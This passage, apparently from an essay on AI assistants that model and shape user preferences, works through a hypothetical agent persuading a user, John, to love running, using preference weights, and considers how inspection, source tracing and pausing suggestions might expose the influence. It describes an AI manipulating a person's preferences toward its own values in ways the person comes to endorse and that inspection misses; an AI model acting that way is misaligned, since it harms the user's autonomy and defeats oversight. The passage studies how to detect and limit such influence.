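Whether the rule allows the agent to persuade John to love running depends on what he would do without the agent. If he would stay on the sofa, the rule allows it. The sofa is worth 0.28 by his original weights and 0.06 by the agent's, while running is worth 0.44 and 0.83, and switching to swims would make things worse by the agent's weights. If he would have gone swimming by himself, the rule forbids the persuasion, because his original weights value the swim at 0.72. The rule prevents the agent from making John worse off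 than he would have been alone, but it doesn't stop the agent from talking him out of something better.

John can find mistakes in the user model by inspecting it, but inspection won't reveal influence that he has come to endorse. If the agent has convinced him that he loves running, he will read "loves running" and approve it. Tracing each entry to its source, as Kay proposed, would help more if the record included the agent's messages. He could then see that he had asked for variety in June and stopped asking after the agent had praised his runs for six weeks.

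The agent could also stop making suggestions for a few weeks and then ask him again what he wants. If he goes back to wanting variety, the agent's suggestions were probably sustaining his enthusiasm for running. If he still loves running, he may have discovered a real preference, or the persuasion may have lasted. His sister or his physiotherapist might know which, since they knew him before he had the agent.
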